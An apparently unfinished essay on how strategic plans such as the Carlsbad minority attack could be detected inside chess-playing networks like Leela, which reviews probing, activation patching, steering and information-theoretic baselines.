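# How to define a long-term strategic plan so that it can be detected inside a chess or Go network

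## Strategic plans in chess and Go, and how a game network is examined

In chess and Go, a strategic plan is an aim that guides many moves and that a player can pursue through different moves in different orders. A tactic is a short, largely forced sequence that wins something concrete, such as a pawn in chess or a few stones in Go. Players use both terms for computer programs too, and will say that a program "planned" a king attack long before the attack began. But programs like AlphaZero learned these games by playing against themselves, and no programmer wrote a plan into them. The claim that such a program planned an attack needs evidence from inside the program or from a close study of its play.

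Collecting that evidence requires first defining "plan". The word could mean a target that the moves are aimed at, such as a pawn or a region, a goal that stays the same over many moves, or a run of moves that fit together. A program might have one of these without the others.

### One pawn structure, several plans

Chess notation names a square by its file (a to h, from White's left) and its rank (1 to 8, from White's side). Players write a pawn move as the square it reaches, such as b4. For other pieces they add a letter in front, so Nf3 is a knight move to f3. Three dots mark a move by Black.

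In the Carlsbad pawn structure, White has pawns on d4 and e3, Black has pawns on d5 and c6, and White's c-pawn and Black's e-pawn are gone. *Lesson 12*, a chess lesson on a University of Maryland, Baltimore County site, reaches it by 1.d4 d5 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Nf6 4.cxd5 exd5 5.Bg5 c6 6.e3. Pawns never move backwards, so the structure tends to last a long time, and players have had about a century to work out how to play it. White has three main plans.

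One such plan is the minority attack. On the a-, b- and c-files White has two pawns against Black's three, and White pushes the b-pawn to b4 and then b5, where it attacks c6. If White captures on c6 and Black recaptures with the b-pawn, no other Black pawn can defend the pawn now on c6. If Black captures on b5 instead, the same is true of the pawn on d5. Either way, Black has a lasting weakness, which White attacks with more and more pieces. According to *Mastering Mini-games*, an article on the chess site Lichess, White usually then wins the pawn or breaks through elsewhere while Black's pieces are defending it.

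White can also play in the center with the pawn break e3-e4. A pawn break is an advance that challenges the opponent's pawns and opens lines. Another Lichess article, *The Main Plans In The Carlsbad Structure*, recommends preparing it with a knight on e2 and a pawn on f3, so that if Black captures on e4, White can recapture with the f-pawn and keep two pawns side by side in the center.

The remaining plan is a kingside attack. Harry Nelson Pillsbury, an American master of the late 1800s, put a knight on e5, supported it with a pawn on f4 and then attacked the king. Thinkers Publishing's *The Carlsbad Pawn Structure Revisited* lists kingside play with f3 and g4, so "kingside attack" covers more than one set of moves.

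The same structure supplies a tactic for comparison. In the position that *The Main Plans In The Carlsbad Structure* discusses, White would like to start Pillsbury's plan at once with 11.Ne5. Black replies 11...Ng4, and now 12.f4 fails to 12...Nxe3 because the f-pawn no longer guards e3. White loses a pawn within three plies, counting from Black's reply (a ply is one move by one player). The refutation works only against this move order at this moment, so White can still prepare Ne5 and return to the plan later.

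Two minority attacks show how loosely a plan fixes its moves. In Petrosian against Krogius (1959), as given in *Lesson 12*, White played b4 on move 10 and b5 on move 11. Black's pawn reached c6 only on move 17, so White began the attack before its usual target was there. White then lined up both rooks on the c-file, brought a knight to c5, exchanged pawns on c6 on move 22 and captured the weak pawn on move 28. Karpov's attack against Lautier in 1995 arose from a different pawn formation. He played b4 on move 20 and b5 only on move 27, and in between he pushed his a-pawn, traded bishops and advanced a pawn in the center. Any chess teacher would classify both games as minority attacks, but a program that searched for one fixed sequence of moves would not find it in both.

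A player may also prepare a plan and then not carry it out, and such a plan is harder to detect. In a Carlsbad game against Paul Keres, Mikhail Botvinnik moved a rook to b1, the natural preparation for b4, and then switched to the central plan. *Mastering Mini-games* calls the rook move a feint, but we can't tell from the move alone whether he meant it as one or changed his mind. White may also have good reason to drop the minority attack if Black answers b4 with ...b5, which can block the b-pawn. A useful definition therefore has to allow for a player having a plan and then abandoning it.

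Go has the same contrast between tactics and plans. Two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid; the stones do not move afterwards, and the players compete to surround empty points. A ladder is a typical tactic, in which one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board, threatening to capture it at every step. A territorial framework, or moyo, is an idea on the scale of a plan. It is a loosely enclosed region that a player hopes to turn into territory, usually marked out by unconnected stones some distance apart. Players spend much of the early game enlarging their own frameworks and invading or reducing their opponent's. Several different moves could extend the same framework, and their order often matters little. A framework is harder to define than a minority attack, because a researcher can identify the attack by a particular square and pawn, but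 two strong players might well draw a framework's edges differently.

### What goes into the network and what comes out

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind built for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is the model for most of the systems whose plans people argue about. It has two parts, a neural network and a search. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, write the network as a function:

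(p, v) = f(z)

Here z is the position turned into numbers, p is a probability for each possible move, and v is the expected result of the game. A network that maps a position to move probabilities is called a policy network.

Researchers often study such a policy network on its own. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers between input and output, and each passes 16,384 numbers, called activations, to the next. Anyone looking for a plan inside the network has to examine these activations.

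The search, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), explores possible future moves with the help of the network's outputs. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, gives the rule for Leela Chess Zero, the open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. At each position the search follows the move with the highest

U = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the lines that begin with that move, and P is the network's probability for it. The search has tried this move n times and all moves in the position N times in total; c is a constant. Suppose, with invented numbers and c = 1, that the search has made 100 tries in a Carlsbad position. The move b4 has P = 0.30 and 59 tries, which gives it a bonus of 0.05 on top of Q. The move e4 has P = 0.05 and only 4 tries, which gives it a bonus of 0.10. The search will try e4 next unless the average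 result of b4 is better by more than 0.05. When the search reaches a new position, it runs the network there and uses the resulting value to update the averages of the moves that led there. In the training games that McGrath and colleagues describe, AlphaZero did this 800 times before each move.

A search line is a sequence of positions that the search explores, and it may never occur on the board. The continuation is the sequence of moves that the players actually make from a position onward. The principal variation is the line that an engine evaluates as best for both sides.

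If the full program plays b4 and later b5, the connection between the two moves might come from the network, the search, or neither, so most work on the network's internals sets the search aside. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) does this with Leela. Leela's network is strong by ordinary human standards even without search. A Lichess account that used only a Leela policy network reached ratings above 2600, far better than most amateurs. The search still influences the network through training, because the network learns to predict the move probabilities that the search produces. McGrath and colleagues point out that this indirectly pushes the network to predict the consequences of moves.

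Networks differ in the input they receive. McGrath and colleagues' version of AlphaZero takes the current board and the seven before it. The grids that hold the earlier boards are called history planes. The full input is 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers, compared with 21 for the current board alone. The current board would be enough to determine the state of the game, and the history makes the network only marginally stronger.

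Jenner and colleagues went further and removed the history. Their Leela network originally took the current board and seven earlier ones as input. They retrained it to behave the same with or without the earlier boards, because their experiments needed slightly altered positions and it is hard to make a believable history for an altered position. Before the retraining, changing the history usually made little difference to the output, but in some positions it made a large difference, for reasons they could not identify. The retrained network played as well as the original. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines another network without history, a 270-million-parameter transformer that reads the position as a FEN string, a standard one-line text description.

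| Network | Input | Internal layout |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (McGrath and colleagues) | Current board and seven earlier ones | 20 layers, each an 8-by-8 grid with 256 numbers per square |
| Leela, convolutional (Poupart) | Current board and seven earlier ones | Grid of squares |
| Leela, transformer (Jenner and colleagues) | Current board only, after retraining | 15 layers, 64 tokens with 768 numbers each |
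| 270M transformer (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*) | Current position only, as text | 18 layers, 79 tokens with 1,024 numbers each |

All four are memoryless, meaning they carry no internal state from one move to the next. History planes supply earlier boards but not earlier activations, so a plan that "persists" is harder to interpret than it sounds.

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, processes units called tokens and lets each draw information from the others through attention. The tokens are pieces of text in a language model, but in the transformer version of Leela they are the 64 squares of the board, so a researcher can examine what the network stores on b5 or c6 at a given layer. The network also scores each move from the final activations on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it reaches. *Chessformer* (2026)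 also uses square tokens, and reports that some internal features that are hard to interpret from whole positions become clear once one knows which squares they respond to. Examining individual squares suits a plan with a definite square, such as b5, but it may suit a kingside attack less well, since the network might not store that plan on any one square.

### Probing, patching and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a labelled property from a network's activations. To look for the minority attack, one would gather many positions, label each by whether White goes on to play it, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label. One would then measure the probe's accuracy on positions it was not trained on. McGrath and colleagues did this for a long list of chess concepts, with up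 to 100,000 training positions per concept, and added a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero. They wanted a weak probe because a powerful one could learn to compute the concept itself, and researchers could then wrongly conclude that the network represents it.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, and the most useful baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the raw input. All of a layer's information about the position comes from the input, but the network can rearrange it so that a simple probe can read it. The gap in accuracy between the two probes measures this. McGrath and colleagues' probes could count one side's pieces from the input planes and from every layer, so that concept showed no gap. Many other concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the input. A raw-input probe could already do well on the minority attack by detecting a pawn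 on c6 and a rook on b1, so only accuracy beyond that would be evidence that the network makes the plan easier to read.

A linear probe can show that a property is easy to read from a layer, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have found something correlated with the property instead of the property itself. The raw-input baseline can reveal that a label is easy to read directly from the board, but even when the probe beats that baseline, the extra information may not be a plan.

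Activation patching tests whether a network uses particular information when it chooses a move. Jenner and colleagues start from a "clean" position and a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as an added pawn. They run the network on the clean position but replace the activations of one component, for example one square at one layer, with those from the copy. They then measure how much the log odds of the best move fall. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that the network plays the move divided by the chance that it does not, so a fall of 1 takes a move from 50% to about 27%. For the Carlsbad structure, the method would need a position where the network prefers b4 and a nearly identical one where it does not.

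Patching can show that the replaced activations carried information that affects the output, but it doesn't show what that information means, and it misses whatever the two positions have in common. The second limit is important for plans. If White would pursue the minority attack in both positions, any activations that represent the attack may be nearly identical, and swapping them would change almost nothing.

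Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the network towards a behavior. The direction is often a concept vector, which researchers take to stand for a concept, and a trained probe's weights can supply one. If adding a "minority attack" vector made b4 more likely, and later b5 and pressure on c6 as well, that would be better evidence than a probe score. McGrath and colleagues discuss direct changes to activations and warn that they may push the network far outside its normal range and produce incoherent results downstream. Steering can show that a direction changes the play, but not that the network relies on that direction without steering.

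### How much of the research concerns plans

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classifies chess research from 2023 to 2026 on humans, engines, neural networks and language models. It covers 84 study families, counting a preprint and its journal version as one. It distinguishes look-ahead, which means exploring concrete future moves and their consequences, from strategic planning, which means constructing or comparing longer-range plans or goals "that organize sequences of actions beyond immediate tactical calculation".

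Of the 84 families, 63 address the choice of a move, 24 address look-ahead, and 17 address strategic planning. Among the 24 families on neural and reinforcement-learning systems, 18 address move choice and 6 address planning. Ciancarini and Pareschi labelled a study as planning only if it directly examined planning. Strong moves alone did not qualify, because an agent can find a good move in several ways without a plan.

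Even six is probably too high a count of attempts to find plans inside a network. The label covers behavioral tests as well as internal ones, and a family that studies several kinds of agent may have tested planning in only one of them. Nobody independently coded all the studies a second time, so individual counts could shift a little, though hardly enough to close the gap between 17 and 63. The map also leaves out Go and everything before 2023.

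Recent studies of network internals also deal mostly with tactics. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks Leela's computation into interpretable pathways and reports finding tactical considerations in them. Many of the features in *Chessformer* correspond to forks and pins, which are tactical motifs, and Jenner and colleagues' evidence of look-ahead comes from puzzles with a single winning move. A practical reason for this focus is that puzzles come with solutions, which researchers can use as labels. In a Carlsbad position, three plans may all be playable, so someone first has to decide what would count as the right label.

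## What probes for future moves detect, and why they miss plans

Experiments with puzzles provide good evidence that a chess network represents future moves. In a single pass, without tree search, Leela's policy network computes information about the move it would play after the opponent's reply. Later studies have traced such moves further ahead and into lines that the network represents but does not play. Each of these studies tests for one known sequence of moves. A strategic plan need not be a single sequence, so these methods can miss plans. They can also detect future moves that are not part of any plan.

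### Choosing positions with one right answer

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a solution at least three plies long. In their running example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. A ply's target square is the square where the piece lands, which is h4 for the third ply.

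Jenner and colleagues kept only 22,500 of the puzzles, or 2.5%. To remove puzzles that simple rules of thumb can solve, they dropped any in which a much weaker network (390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million) gave one of the solver's moves more than a 10% chance. They also required Leela to give each of the solver's moves at least a 50% chance, explaining that when Leela fails a puzzle, it may be representing any of many wrong continuations, and they would not know which one to look for. Finally, they required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least a 50% chance. If the opponent had several reasonable replies, the third ply would depend on which one was played, and no probe could predict it well.

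The filters skewed the sample towards sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first ply, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects described below are weaker in the other 17%.

### Patching, an attention head and a probe

Activation patching uses an altered copy of each position. To make these copies, a program tried a few hundred small changes to each position and kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's. From these, it picked the change that affected the weak network's output least. The importance of that change should be apparent only to a player who looks ahead.

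Jenner and colleagues then replaced the activations on one square at a time. At layer 10, doing this on the third ply's target square lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. They compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first ply's target. That effect averaged 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%, even though it was the maximum over some 60 squares.

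They also found one route by which this information reaches the first move. The network has 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads that move information between squares in parallel. Head 12 in layer 12, or L12H12, often moves information from the third ply's target square to the first ply's. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. Setting only the weight between those two target squares to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

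Other heads follow the moves of one kind of piece. When the third ply was a rook move, the team blocked the information that the "rook heads" pass on from the rook's destination square. Such interventions cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, so these heads seem to help Leela compute what a piece would do after it moved.

The probe copies the form of L12H12. Given the first ply's target square t, it scores every square y as a candidate for the third ply's target:

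score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

h_y and h_t each hold the 768 activations on one of the two squares, U and V are learned matrices that reduce them to 32 numbers each, and c is a learned constant. A softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square in 92% of the puzzles held back for testing. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

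This is strong evidence that, in hard tactical positions with one forced solution, Leela represents the move at the third ply and uses it to choose the first move. Jenner and colleagues did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position or test whether it compares several lines.

### Longer lines and second choices

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network on solutions of up to seven plies. Probe accuracy fell for moves further ahead and was low for the seventh ply, though still higher than on a random network. Cruz suggests that seven plies may be close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

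The results also depended heavily on which plies landed on the same square. Cruz numbers the target squares in order of appearance, so "112" is a line whose first two plies land on one square and whose third lands on another. L12H12 matters most in "112" puzzles. In "123" puzzles, where all three plies land on different squares, patching any single attention head had little effect. The fifth ply's target square mattered a great deal in "11223" lines and hardly at all in "11233" lines. The method may therefore be hard to extend to plans, which usually consist of quiet moves to different squares, with few captures linking them.

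Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which Leela gave about equal probability. Altering the third ply's target square in one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. We would expect this if Leela compares the two lines, and it goes beyond what Jenner and colleagues had tested. L12H12 also carried information back along some lines other than Leela's top choice. Cruz could not settle whether any of this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

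### Solutions that Leela finds and does not play

A network *represents* a line if researchers can read the line's moves from the network's activations or change its output by altering those activations. It *adopts* the line if it plays those moves. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so representation and adoption always occurred together in their data.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found many puzzles in which a middle layer of the same Leela network ranked the winning move first but the full network played something else. They obtained move probabilities for each layer by taking its activations, skipping the remaining layers and applying the final output stage. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, against 23,601 that Leela solves. They also required that Leela give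 each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could complete the solution even though it didn't play the first move.

Nearly all the signs of look-ahead were still present. A probe identified the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Patching the third ply's target square again had an unusually large effect. In one forgotten mate in two, Leela gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8%, and zeroing the single L12H12 weight lowered that to 1.0%. So even a causal effect on a move's probability does not show that the network adopts the line, because the line can raise the probability of a move that the network still ranks below another.

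Leela preferred a quiet move in 68.3% of forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned to favor safe moves. To test this, they computed a steering direction in the activations that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Adding it at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved.

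The late layers add most of Leela's playing strength. In a tournament between the layers, the moves read out after layer 11 were rated 1117 and those of the full network 2268, so the late layers' changes must improve the choice of move far more often than they worsen it. Sandmann and colleagues measured these layers' preference for quiet moves by how a single move changes quantities such as king safety and threats. A general preference for safety is not a strategic plan, because it has no particular aim and does not organize the moves that follow.

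### Look-ahead or learned patterns

Some people doubt that Leela looks ahead much at all. In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, p.b. (2024) argues that the same results would appear if Leela had learned many patterns several moves long. In the running example, the knight sacrifice works only if the rook can reach h4. A network that had memorized when this sacrifice works would also need information about h4, so damaging that information would make the sacrifice less likely in that network too.

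To test this, p.b. used problems composed by people, which are unlike the positions in Leela's training games. In 1,895 of them, only one move wins. Leela ranked that move first in slightly more than half. But when it did so in a checkmate problem, its value output gave White only about a 40% chance of winning, regardless of the mate's length, compared with about 30% in mates it missed. A player who had seen the mate would be nearly certain of winning. Leela also solved longer mates somewhat more often than shorter ones, the opposite of what calculation would produce. p.b. concluded that Leela relies mostly on patterns, though some look-ahead may occasionally contribute.

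A co-author of the look-ahead paper replied under the post that these problems are probably too hard for Leela, which may often find the first move because it looks natural, without working out the moves that follow. Jenner and colleagues' weak-network filter removes many such cases. I think the reply is a fair answer to the 40% figure, but it also implies that the evidence for look-ahead covers a small part of chess.

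On ordinary puzzles, accuracy falls with length, as expected. Lin and colleagues tested a newer Leela network, BT4, on Lichess mate puzzles and found that its accuracy fell from 99.6% for mate in one to 70.7% for mate in five. This removes one of p.b.'s reasons for doubt, at least for these puzzles, but it does not prove that the network calculates. A network that only recognized patterns could also do worse on longer puzzles, because longer patterns are rarer and, if a puzzle counts as solved only when every move is right, there are more chances to fail.

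Cruz's results are some evidence against separate memorized patterns. L12H12 responded to the same arrangement of target squares at plies 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism. Still, there may be no clear boundary between a very general pattern and a simple calculation. The distinction makes little difference to the question of plans, because in either case the network is representing a short, largely forced line.

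### Features from ordinary games

A method that does not need a solution in advance could work on positions other than puzzles. Lin and colleagues come closest to such a method. They trained replacements for all of BT4's attention and feed-forward layers, using positions from ordinary rated games. Each replacement layer has 16,384 "sparse features", of which only 30 are active on a given square, and the hope is that each feature represents something a person can recognize. In principle, this training could produce a feature for a minority attack without anyone having labelled examples of one.

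The published table of 21 features has no category for pawn structure or plans. The features respond to such things as an enemy knight, the square a piece is about to leave, a possible queen exchange, the squares a bishop can reach or a checkmate threat. Two respond to the whole board, one when Leela evaluates the position as nearly won and the other when it evaluates it as nearly lost.

That is weak evidence that such features are absent. Lin and colleagues call the table non-exhaustive, and the two replacement layers for each of BT4's 15 layers contain about 490,000 features in total. They also checked every listed feature against a hand-written rule, such as "active on squares that a bishop can reach". Nobody has an equally simple rule for "White is preparing a minority attack", so a feature for it would be hard to verify even if someone found it. They mention their own "limited ability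 to understand board-level characteristics" as one reason some features remain uninterpreted.

Another of their measurements could be adapted to detect plans. For the two moves that BT4 rates highest in a position, they took the 100 features with the most influence on each and divided the number of shared features by the number in either set. This overlap averaged 7%, or roughly 13 shared features, against 0.17% for randomly chosen features. They did not sort the pairs by the purpose of the moves. If BT4 represents plans, two moves that prepare the same plan should share more features than two equally good moves that prepare different ones. In a Carlsbad position, one could compare Rb1 and b4, which prepare the same plan, with b4 and f3, which prepare different ones. The pairs would need careful matching, because moves of the same piece also share features. The overlap rose to 13.7% when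 both moves started from the same square.

### Why quiet positions fall outside the method

A typical Carlsbad position would fail the filters because it has no single solution and Black usually has several sensible replies. The weak network might also give a natural move like Rb1 a probability above 10%, and Jenner and colleagues would then discard the position as too easy.

A researcher could drop the filters and use a strong engine's principal variation as the label. In a quiet position, though, the best few moves are often almost equal, and the engine's preferred line can change when it searches for longer. If a probe failed to predict the fifth ply, we could not tell whether the network had no plan or a different plan from the engine's.

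This restriction matters because skill at puzzles appears to be a poor stand-in for skill at chess. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) note in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that interpretability studies examine these networks "almost entirely through tactical puzzles". They trained a Leela network further in several ways. The version trained only on puzzles gained the most in tactics but lost about 260 rating points in actual play, a gap at which the original network would score about 82% in a match between the two. The extra training may have damaged many abilities besides strategy, so this result does not measure how much of Leela's strength comes from plans, but it does show that puzzles leave out much of what makes the network strong.

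Researchers can run causal experiments on quiet moves, which capture nothing, give no check and create no new attack. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how the scores of several kinds of move changed, including the highest-scoring quiet move in each position. This method needs no puzzle solution. It shows which heads affect the quiet move, and that their center of influence shifts to later layers as the chosen rating rises. But Litman did not label the moves by purpose, so a rook move that prepares b4 and a king move that avoids a future check would both count as quiet moves.

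The same problem affects patching. In a puzzle, the log odds of the winning move are a good measure of whether the network still finds the solution. But suppose a small change to a Carlsbad position makes b4 temporarily impossible, and the network plays a3 to prepare it. The log odds of b4 collapse although the plan hasn't changed. The log odds of a move can also stay almost the same when the plan does change. For example, the network might play Rb1 for the minority attack in one position and as a waiting move in the other.

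### The advance to b5 at ply 5 and at ply 13

The two invented continuations below start from a Carlsbad position in which both sides have castled and White is to move. (After 6.e3 the game could go 6...Be7 7.Bd3 O-O 8.Qc2 Nbd7 9.Nf3 Re8 10.O-O Nf8, where O-O means castling.) White carries out the minority attack in both.

| Ply | Side | Continuation A | Continuation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Rab1 | Rab1 |
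| 2 | Black | Be6 | a5 |
| 3 | White | b4 | a3 |
| 4 | Black | Rc8 | Be6 |
| 5 | White | **b5** | b4 |
| 6 | Black | | axb4 |
| 7 | White | | axb4 |
| 8 | Black | | h6 |
| 9 | White | | Bxf6 |
| 10 | Black | | Bxf6 |
| 11 | White | | Rfc1 |
| 12 | Black | | Be7 |
| 13 | White | | **b5** |

In B, Black's pawn on a5 covers b4, so White has to play a3 first. Black then attacks the bishop on g5, and White exchanges it before continuing. A chess player would say that White had the same plan in both continuations but took longer to carry it out in B.

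Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the target square of the fifth ply. The correct answer is b5 in A and b4 in B. Both continuations start from the same position, so Leela without history planes computes the same activations for both. White's first move is also the same, so the probe receives identical input in both cases and must be wrong in at least one. If it predicts b5, it counts as wrong in B even though White is working towards the advance to b5.

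Moving the label to ply 13 does not help, because it would fit B but miss A, where White has already played b5 by then and may be attacking c6. Ply 13 is also far beyond the seventh ply, where Cruz's probes were already inaccurate. Training a separate probe for every ply does not help either, because each one still has to predict when the advance will come, and that depends on Black's replies.

Variation in timing could severely lower a probe's score. In a set of positions where White always carries out the minority attack, b5 might come equally often at plies 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. A probe that had found the plan perfectly, and so always answered b5, would be right about the fifth ply one time in six, or 17%. Jenner and colleagues' probe scored almost as much, 15%, on a random network. The tasks differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a researcher who saw 17% would probably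 conclude that the network had no plan.

A probe can also give a false positive for a plan. If Black had pieces on a6 and c6, a White pawn on b5 would attack both and could win one of them. A probe might then predict b5 with high accuracy, and Leela might depend on that square when choosing its first move. The result would look like a success by every test that Jenner and colleagues used, but the advance would be a tactic. A correct prediction of b5 does not show whether White plays it to win a piece or to weaken c6 for the rest of the game.

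Even a probe that overcame these problems would show only that the network represents the advance. In the Carlsbad structure, Leela could well represent both b5 and the central break e4, much as it represented both lines in Cruz's puzzles. If it then played f3 and e4, the probe would have correctly detected b5 even though White had not adopted the minority attack. Confirming a plan therefore also requires evidence from the moves that follow. Some of that evidence has to come from positions where the opponent's replies disrupt the original move order, since a network that merely represented one line would not be expected to return to it.

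### Reading squares with a different label

The problem comes from using a label that specifies one ply of one line. Researchers can still read information from individual squares if they choose a different label. For b5, the label could be whether a white pawn will reach it at any time in the next 20 plies. The answer is yes in both continuations, so the probe no longer has to predict Black's delaying moves.

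Similar probes could predict what will happen on other squares, such as whether White will attack c6 with more pieces than now, or whether a white rook will reach the c-file. No single prediction amounts to a plan, but if the activations carried all of this information together, in many Carlsbad positions with different move orders, they would contain much of what a player means by a minority attack. Probes that read one square at a time have already found look-ahead in networks that play the box-pushing game Sokoban.

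Probes for the next few plies would still be useful alongside such labels. A plan sets White's goal, but each step also has to be safe when White plays it. Pillsbury's knight move to e5 can be part of a good plan and still lose a pawn if White plays it one move too early. Leela might use short look-ahead to decide whether b5 works now, and some other computation to decide whether b5 is worth playing at all. The studies so far give evidence only for the short look-ahead.

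A 20-ply label would still need the raw-input baseline, because the pieces on the board can already make b5 easy to guess.

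## Telling a plan apart from the position on the board

In a Carlsbad position, the advance to b5 is easy to guess from the pawns alone. The pawns often change little over ten moves, so any signal in the network that tracks them will change little too. If a "minority attack" probe scores high from move 11 to move 25, this wouldn't show that the network kept to a plan, because a simple detector for pawns on c6, d5, d4 and e3 could produce the same scores.

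The problem is worse when the network keeps no memory between moves, because a signal inside it can then persist from move 11 to move 12 only if something in the input persists, usually something on the board.

Removing the board's influence is hard in practice. Poupart tried using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes activations as a small number of active features. Poupart paired each starting position with later positions from a good line and from a poor one. One group of features was meant to hold what the two lines share, mainly the starting position, and the other was meant to hold how they differ. If the split had worked, a linear probe should have been able to tell which line a position came from using the second group but not the first. The probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.57 with the second group and 0.54 with the first, so the split made little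 difference and neither group revealed much.

### What activations can add to the position

Write x for a network's complete input, h for its activations and y for a label such as "White's pawn reaches b5 within 20 plies". The input determines the activations, so

I(h; y | x) = 0

I is mutual information, here the number of bits by which h reduces uncertainty about y for someone who already has x. That person could compute h by running the network on x, so h adds no information about y. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) likewise argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's internal representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself.

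A plan signal therefore cannot literally contain more information than the position. The claim that it contains "more than the position" has to mean something weaker. It could mean that the signal contains more than a list of named features, such as the pawn structure and the kings' positions, or more than a limited probe can extract from the raw board.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to measure both. They give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain full information about the opponent's plans, but it is useless to anyone without the computing power to decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes:

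H_V(y | x) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(x → y) = H_V(y | ∅) − H_V(y | x)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true label y after seeing x, and ∅ means that it sees nothing. A predictor that always gives the true label a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit per case, and one that always gives it 100% has no loss. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with information theory because the computation only makes existing information easier to use.

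To measure what activations add to a baseline B, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on B alone and another on B and h together:

I_V(h → y | B) = H_V(y | B) − H_V(y | B, h)

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of B changes the answer. In a set of positions, White and Black have each castled kingside half the time and queenside the other half, independently of each other. White launches a pawn storm against Black's king exactly when the kings are on opposite sides. One activation in the network equals 1 in those positions and 0 in the rest.

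| What the predictor sees | Loss of the best linear probe | Loss of the best unlimited predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Raw board | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Raw board and the activation | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Named feature "kings on opposite sides" | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Named feature and the activation | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A linear probe on the raw board can do no better than 50%, because White storms half the time whatever square one king is on, taken alone. The storm depends on the combination of the two kings' squares, which a linear probe cannot compute. Adding the activation to the raw board therefore gives a linear probe 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information, and an unlimited predictor 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

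But the activation only detects opposite-side castling, which is a fact about the position and not a plan. Using that named feature as the baseline reveals this, because the gain drops to 0 bits even for the linear probe. The raw board as baseline shows whether the network has computed something useful, and named features then test whether that something is an ordinary fact that any chess player could read off the board. However, the list of named features may be incomplete, and a researcher who forgot to include opposite-side castling would have wrongly reported a plan.

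### Scores need a floor and a ceiling

Training the probe on B and h together works better than comparing two separate probes. A late layer might discard the pawn structure and keep only information about which plan White will follow. A probe on that layer alone could predict worse than a probe on the pawn structure, even though the layer adds information the pawn structure lacks. Hewitt and colleagues found a mild version of this in the language model ELMo. Relative to a baseline of word identity, information about parts of speech appeared to fall from 0.20 bits in one layer to 0.16 in the next. When they included the baseline in both probes, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20.

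The choice of label matters as much as the baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined probes on a network trained on the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. A simple predictor based on who placed each disc, ignoring all flips, classified 80% of squares correctly. The linear probe for "black, white or empty" reached only 74%, so it gave no evidence that the network tracks flips. When the labels were "mine, theirs or empty", a linear probe reached 99%, compared with 81% for the simple predictor.

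Garg calls the simple predictor's score the floor and the best possible score from the full input the ceiling, and reports how much of the gap a probe covers:

share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

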